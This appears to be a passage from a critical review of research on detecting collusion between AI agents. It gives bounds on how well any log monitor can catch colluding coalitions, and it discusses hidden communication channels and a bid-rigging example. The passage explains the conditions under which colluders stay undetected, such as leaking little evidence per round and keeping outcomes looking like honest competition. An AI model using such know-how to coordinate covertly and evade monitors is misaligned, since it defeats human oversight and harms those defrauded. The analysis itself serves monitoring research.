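Some coordination may leave too little evidence for any detector. Ghanem proposes a limit that depends on how different the log looks when agents collude. The difference, *ε*, is the relative entropy between the behaviour of honest and colluding agents. It is 0 if the two produce identical patterns, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart. For a false-alarm rate *f*, every possible test satisfies

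recall ≤ *f* + √(*ε*/2)

If *ε* is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of coalitions. If the monitor sees only half of the colluders' messages, and each message adds evidence independently, the maximum falls to about 4.5%. The limit applies to community detection too, because building a network from the log adds no new information.

The inequality follows from standard results in statistics. Ghanem labels the numbers in the paper's results tables as placeholders for future measurements, so nobody yet knows how large *ε* is for real agents.

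Ghanem also argues that there is a rate of hidden communication, in bits per round, below which no monitor can do meaningfully better than chance. Extra tools should raise this threshold because they give colluders more places to hide information. Ghanem says that tools lower it, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

Such a rate can't be a fixed number if evidence builds up over time. With *ε* at 0.005 per round and independent rounds, the total after 100 rounds is 0.5, and the maximum recall rises from 6% to 51%, though a real detector may do much worse. Still, to stay equally hard to detect, a coalition would have to leave less evidence per round the longer it operated. Watching for longer doesn't help only if a channel's *ε* is exactly 0. Mohsin and Rahman cite theoretical work from 2022 showing that hidden messages can, in principle, be impossible to spot from the text alone.

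Colluders may not need to communicate much. If four suppliers take turns winning contracts, they need only two bits per round to name the next winner. But they also have to act on the agreement, and the bids, winners and prices are usually in the log. These count towards *ε* even if the messages look ordinary. A coalition can stay below the limit only if its results also look like those of honest competitors, and that becomes harder as it wins more contracts at inflated prices.
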